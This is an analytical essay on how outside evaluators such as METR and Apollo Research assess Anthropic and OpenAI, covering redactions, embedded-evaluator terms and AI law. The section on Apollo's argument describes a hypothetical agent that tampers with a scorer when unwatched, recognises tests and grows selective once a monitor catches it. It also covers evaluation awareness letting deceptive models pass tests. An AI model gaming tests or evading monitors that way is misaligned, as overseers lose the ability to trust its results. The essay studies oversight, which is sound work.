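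Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. But METR's central figures can also support the opposite answer. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of the threshold. If the pace tripled, the same calculation gives 2.6, well past it. The answer therefore depends partly on the 80% estimate and partly on how Anthropic's policy counts the other causes of the increase. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate.

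The public may later be able to check some of the remaining evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Those models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate hadn't changed, which thezvi points out one could argue from the public models alone. If Anthropic releases them, others can test them and check the scores, though this would reveal much less about what caused the acceleration.

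Anthropic's evidence included informal polls on its internal Slack, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow Anthropic down within 12 months. It found no significant ones, but it has little confidence in that answer because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. These changes are a good argument for deep access, since a team that had left after the first batch of data might have published a different conclusion. They are also a reason for readers to be careful with METR's final view.

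### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

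The roadmap argument resembles the UK institute's reason for hiding its biology questions. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for withholding information about a safety risk from the public. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers, which fits both reasons equally well. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It is hard to say whether the planned sale gave Anthropic more reason to publish or to redact, since news of rapid progress could attract investors as well as worry regulators.

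In March, METR had been able to tell readers much more about redacted material. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report had five redactions, and METR assessed each one and corrected Anthropic's label on one that concerned operational security as well as public safety. It concluded that disclosing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. In November, METR could say that its conclusions depended on redacted material, but its stated rights did not include judging whether Anthropic should have removed it.

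A report can also rest on secret evidence without containing any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, notes that Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions but had relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. Summaries of unpublished evidence like this survey are easier to overlook than a blacked-out paragraph, which shows readers that something is missing.

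### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, three weeks before METR's report came out, Anthropic announced a new arrangement with better terms. Six METR researchers became embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. McCandlish said the work behind the November report was separate and had begun earlier, which explains why that report's redaction terms were much broader.

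OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access there too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI safety. The table sets out the main terms, based on Anthropic's announcement and Mowshowitz's description of the OpenAI agreements in thezvi.

| Arrangement | Subject | Main terms |
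|---|---|---|
| METR's data review at Anthropic, August to October | How much AI speeds up research | Anthropic may redact anything not public. METR may disclose that it did so and whether findings depend on it |
| METR embedded at Anthropic (third tier) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto and may redact only narrow, predefined categories. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
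| Anthropic's second tier | Varies | Less access than the third tier, with similar publication rights |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain their effect |
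| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

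In OpenAI's pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

How much Anthropic's October terms improve on the earlier ones depends on what the "narrow" categories cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists them as customer data, privileged information and model architecture, none of which METR can see anyway. If that list is complete, Anthropic could no longer remove much of what it removed in November. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that the company also regards information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. METR's first report under the new terms should show how narrow the categories are.

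The most useful change is probably that METR can dispute a redaction in public. Anthropic would have to consider that METR might publicly call a redaction unjustified. METR can't reveal the redacted passage, so readers would still have to choose between the two organisations' descriptions of it.

At OpenAI, much of the criticism was about limits on whom the assessors may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors,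 and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but asking for confirmation could reveal to OpenAI what its staff had said. Employees have some reason to worry. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new terms.

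Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further by questioning whether the assessors are independent, partly because OpenAI often approves the individual members of their teams. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The published terms support the complaint that the assessors don't have employee-like access. They don't show that OpenAI can dictate the findings, and Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz identifies a more serious gap, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's work at Anthropic does cover that company's practices.

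### Apollo's argument for examining the training

Apollo Research wants access to more than the finished model because it thinks tests of that model can't rule out deception. Its reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use (Apollo Research, 2026). A model that has this ability and is capable of deception could behave well in every test and differently after release.

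Two agents could both repair the bookshop's postage code honestly in 100 test runs after learning different things in training. Suppose the first learned to do the work, while the second learned that tampering with the scorer earned a reward as long as nobody seemed to be watching. Their test results would be identical, and keeping the tasks secret wouldn't help, because the second agent only has to recognise that it is in a test. Earlier checkpoints and training records might reveal the difference, for example by showing that the second agent tampered often until a monitor began to catch it, and then became more selective.

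Apollo's project at OpenAI follows this reasoning. It will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised to give Apollo selected checkpoints, training data and records of behaviour that its own monitors flagged.

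Apollo Research, which argues more broadly for outside review of training, suggests that a third party could read the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. It acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But outsiders can specialise in detecting this kind of deception and apply what they learn at several companies, provided that such reviews become normal. Apollo does this work, so it would benefit if they did. Its point about final checkpoints is still sound. It also makes public trust harder to establish, because a company may never publish the training records of its best model, whereas a custodian can publish a private task after retiring it.

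### Whether the public should accept secret results

Contamination is the usual reason given for keeping tests secret, and it is a real problem, since models have recited public test items. But it justifies hiding only the tasks and their answers. Publishing a figure for how fast Anthropic's training methods improved last spring wouldn't spoil a later measurement, so the reason for keeping METR's time-horizon tasks secret doesn't justify secrecy in METR's Anthropic report.

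Outsiders can still check some results when the tasks are secret. The HCAST contributor could challenge METR's time-horizon trend because METR publishes results for each task. Readers of the Anthropic report can't do this for its most important claim, that AI caused most of the acceleration. A second evaluator could help by studying the same data and writing down its conclusions before seeing METR's. Because the evidence is so ambiguous, a disagreement between the two would be very informative. METR could also publish a fingerprint of its full report now and release the text once the figures were too old to help a competitor.

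Danger can justify keeping some things secret when contamination doesn't, such as retired questions about pathogens. Anthropic may also be right that its data would help others accelerate. But danger doesn't justify hiding how often a custodian finds faulty tasks. FrontierMath's errors would have harmed its scores just as much if the problems had been about weapons.

Another objection is that evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. Both companies also choose their reviewers. METR uses the companies' free access and tokens for its own research as well as its assessments, and an evaluator that lost this support would be much less able to work. Even a government body can lose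 access, as the UK institute apparently did in September.

METR's record is some evidence against the worry. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the size and wording of the staff survey and said the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more internal data than before. That is a good sign, but a company may forgive criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that delays a product.

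Companies can also limit an investigation by giving investigators little time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI, spread over three visits. According to Mother Jones, the researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

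Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks and much of the examiners' work is confidential. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, whereas METR has six people who would struggle just to read everything.

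The difference in legal power seems to matter more than the difference in the number of people. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit, and the examiners work for a public authority that can order the bank to change. In the United States, their confidential reports belong to the regulator, so the regulator decides what to disclose. Anthropic itself decides what counts as too sensitive, within the limits of its contract with METR. Banking shows that the public can accept inspections it never sees, at least when the institution conducting them answers to lawmakers.

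METR answers to its board and donors, not to voters. That would matter more if a government or company made METR's private judgement the trigger for a binding restriction, but for now METR only gives its opinion and can't stop a release or fine anyone. Elected governments aren't always open either. The US government's testing centre has recently been silent, and METR has told the public more than the centre has about how fast Anthropic was accelerating.

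### What the law provides

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to test a model without the developer's consent. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access through an API or other means, including source code, and fine a company that refuses. The Act requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and the effectiveness of inspections, which probably allows the Commission to keep its test tasks private. The Act doesn't specify how to protect those tasks on a developer's servers, how to check them for errors or when to release them.

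American rules deal mostly with developers' conduct and documents. California's SB 53 lets large developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents it requires them to publish. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. METR negotiated similar terms in its contracts, but without the useful requirement to keep the full text. The SB 53 rules apply only to those safety documents, not to an outside evaluator's report or test tasks.

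California's auditor registry can help the public see who is doing the auditing, and an audit requirement such as Illinois's SB 315 makes outside review less dependent on a developer's invitation. Neither, on its own, determines who may see an auditor's tests or how long they stay secret. METR has compared the Illinois law with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

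Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. The very different terms at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the accord leaves each company to negotiate access and secrecy for itself. A company that narrowed an evaluator's access might break its word but would face no legal penalty under the accord. In Britain, MPs have proposed a regulator that could demand independent checks, but no law creates one yet.

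Courts and legislatures can sometimes obtain documents that an evaluator has agreed to keep secret. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and a court could order the company to produce internal records. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and wants Congress to see METR's full report. A committee could read the 100 pages in private and tell the public whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions, without publishing the details that Anthropic says would help its competitors.
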